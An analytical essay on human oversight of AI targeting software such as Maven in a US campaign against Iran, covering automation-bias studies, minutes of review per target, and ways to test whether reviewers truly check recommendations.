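The most promising measures make people think before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) compared several designs with 199 participants. Some participants received the AI's recommendation with an explanation. Others had to make their own decision first, wait for the recommendation or ask for it. These extra steps reduced overreliance more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped most.

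In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) asked participants to judge whether defendants were guilty, with support from an AI that was sometimes wrong. Participants who saw the AI's mistaken assessment before recording their own judgment were less accurate than those who judged first.

Maven could apply this by asking an analyst to identify a vehicle before showing the detector's label, or to list the protected sites near a depot before opening the model's list. The two answers would then be more independent, and staff would know to check any disagreement between them. Agent Network is meant to do the opposite and give a commander a finished option at the start. A confirmation button doesn't solve this, because the person only decides whether to accept an answer already on the screen.

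These measures take time, and users tend to dislike them. A command that chooses software by how fast staff work or how much they like using it will probably reject them. A command could reduce the burden by requiring an independent judgment only for certain targets, such as buildings in towns or sites with old imagery. Reviewers would still miss a school if nothing in its record indicated that it was one.

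Organisation also affects how people use automation. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares the Army's Patriot air-defense system with the Navy's Aegis. Both can fire automatically, but the Navy's training and procedures emphasise the crew's control more. During the Iraq war in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down a British and a US aircraft, killing three people. The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because the two services' equipment and surroundings also differ, but it suggests that a person's presence is a poor measure of control if that person has been trained to let the system run.

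### Minutes per target

The first day of the Iran war gives a rough idea of how much time reviewers might have. US forces struck about 1,000 targets in 24 hours. If one reviewer at a time had examined all of them that day, each target would have received about 1.4 minutes. With 20 reviewers on duty at all times, which would take 40 people on 12-hour shifts, each target would have received about 29 minutes.

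The same calculation gives very different results for other rates. The later rate in the table is the average from March 11 to the end of the campaign's first 38 days. The hourly rate is the Army's goal for firing units. The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* describes this goal as "choosing and dismissing targets".

| Rate | One reviewer on duty | 20 reviewers on duty |
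|---|---|---|
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 1.44 minutes each | 28.8 minutes each |
| 290 targets in 24 hours | About 5 minutes each | About 99 minutes each |
| 1,000 decisions in an hour | 3.6 seconds each | 72 seconds each |

Half an hour could be enough to check a recent image and a few reports about an isolated radar station. It would be short for an office building in a city, where analysts would need to establish who works there and who lives next door. The 28.8 minutes would fall to 14.4 if two people had to check every target, and to 7.2 if staff also examined and rejected one candidate for every target struck. The Pentagon has not published the number of reviewers, so none of these figures is an estimate of what happened.

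A more serious objection is that staff prepare many targets long before a war. Suppose 20 reviewers had worked 12 hours a day for ten days on 900 of the 1,000 targets, which would have given them 160 minutes for each. On the first day, 20 people on duty around the clock would have had almost five hours of working time for each of the other 100. On those assumptions, the number of strikes in a day would be very weak evidence that reviews were rushed.

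The objection is right that the review and the strike happen at different times. But according to Bloomberg's sources, staff had much less time to settle the target lists before the attack on Iran than in past conflicts. An early review also goes out of date, so someone must confirm shortly before the strike that the building still has the same use. More time helps only if reviewers look at new evidence, since staff had examined the record of the Minab school several times without correcting it.

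The average also hides the hardest cases. Headquarters might spend three hours reviewing a command post and three minutes reviewing a launcher that is about to drive away. The reported average of about 90 minutes would make both reviews look careful, though the launcher got only three minutes. This is why the pace of a campaign matters even when most of its targets are old. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* identifies the scale and speed of the US and Israeli operations, rather than the use of AI for targeting, as what was new in Iran.

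### Whether software frees time for checking

Critics argue that fast software leads to hasty approval. Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, told the BBC that the emphasis on speed and scale left very little time for "meaningful verification" of targets, and that people who hand their critical thinking to software come to depend on it. According to Klare, Nilza Amaral of Chatham House worried that approval could become "a mere formality". Neither presented measurements from Maven, but the experiments make their concern plausible.

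Defenders reply that software can do the slow work and leave people more time to think. Mosley called Maven a "support tool" that gathers information people would otherwise have to process piece by piece. He denied that it rushed commanders, and called their speed a "consequence of the increased efficiency".

An officer's account of a mistake made without AI supports part of this. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) describes leading a US Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts suggested that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He gave the team permission to shoot, and they fired on the wrong location. Two Rangers were wounded. Ramos thinks that software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

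People can therefore reinforce one another's errors without a machine. Ramos still opposes letting software make the lethal decision, particularly in close ground combat, where a soldier has to judge what a person by the road intends. His distinction between informing a decision and making it is useful, but a model that flags contradictions has to be independent of the reports it checks. A model that summarised the same intercepts and sightings as one confident warning would have made his mistake more likely.

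How much time people have to check a target also depends on how the command uses the time that software saves. A target might take an hour, with 50 minutes for gathering information and 10 for checking it. If software cuts the gathering to 10 minutes, the staff could keep their old pace and spend 50 minutes checking each target, or they could process three times as many targets and still spend 10 minutes checking each. Both are efficient, but only the first improves the review. The public figures for Maven measure only speed.

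Maven's logs probably contain the data that would show whether the critics or the defenders are right. The most useful data would be how long a reviewer takes to approve a target after opening its file, and whether the reviewer opened the images and reports behind the summary. Analysts could compare these between planned and dynamic targets, quiet and busy days, and the start and end of a shift. Reviewers should open more of the evidence after the software is introduced if it frees time for checking, and less as the queue grows if it encourages haste.

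Rejection rates would be harder to interpret. If reviewers reject one recommended target in a hundred, the recommendations may be excellent, or the reviewers may be approving nearly everything regardless of quality. The Pentagon could tell the difference by planting known errors in an exercise. Among 1,000 target files, 50 might contain an old image, give a wrong location or omit a clinic. If reviewers caught 45 of these, their review would be a real check, but if they caught only 5, it would be close to a formality, even if they had spent half an hour on every file.
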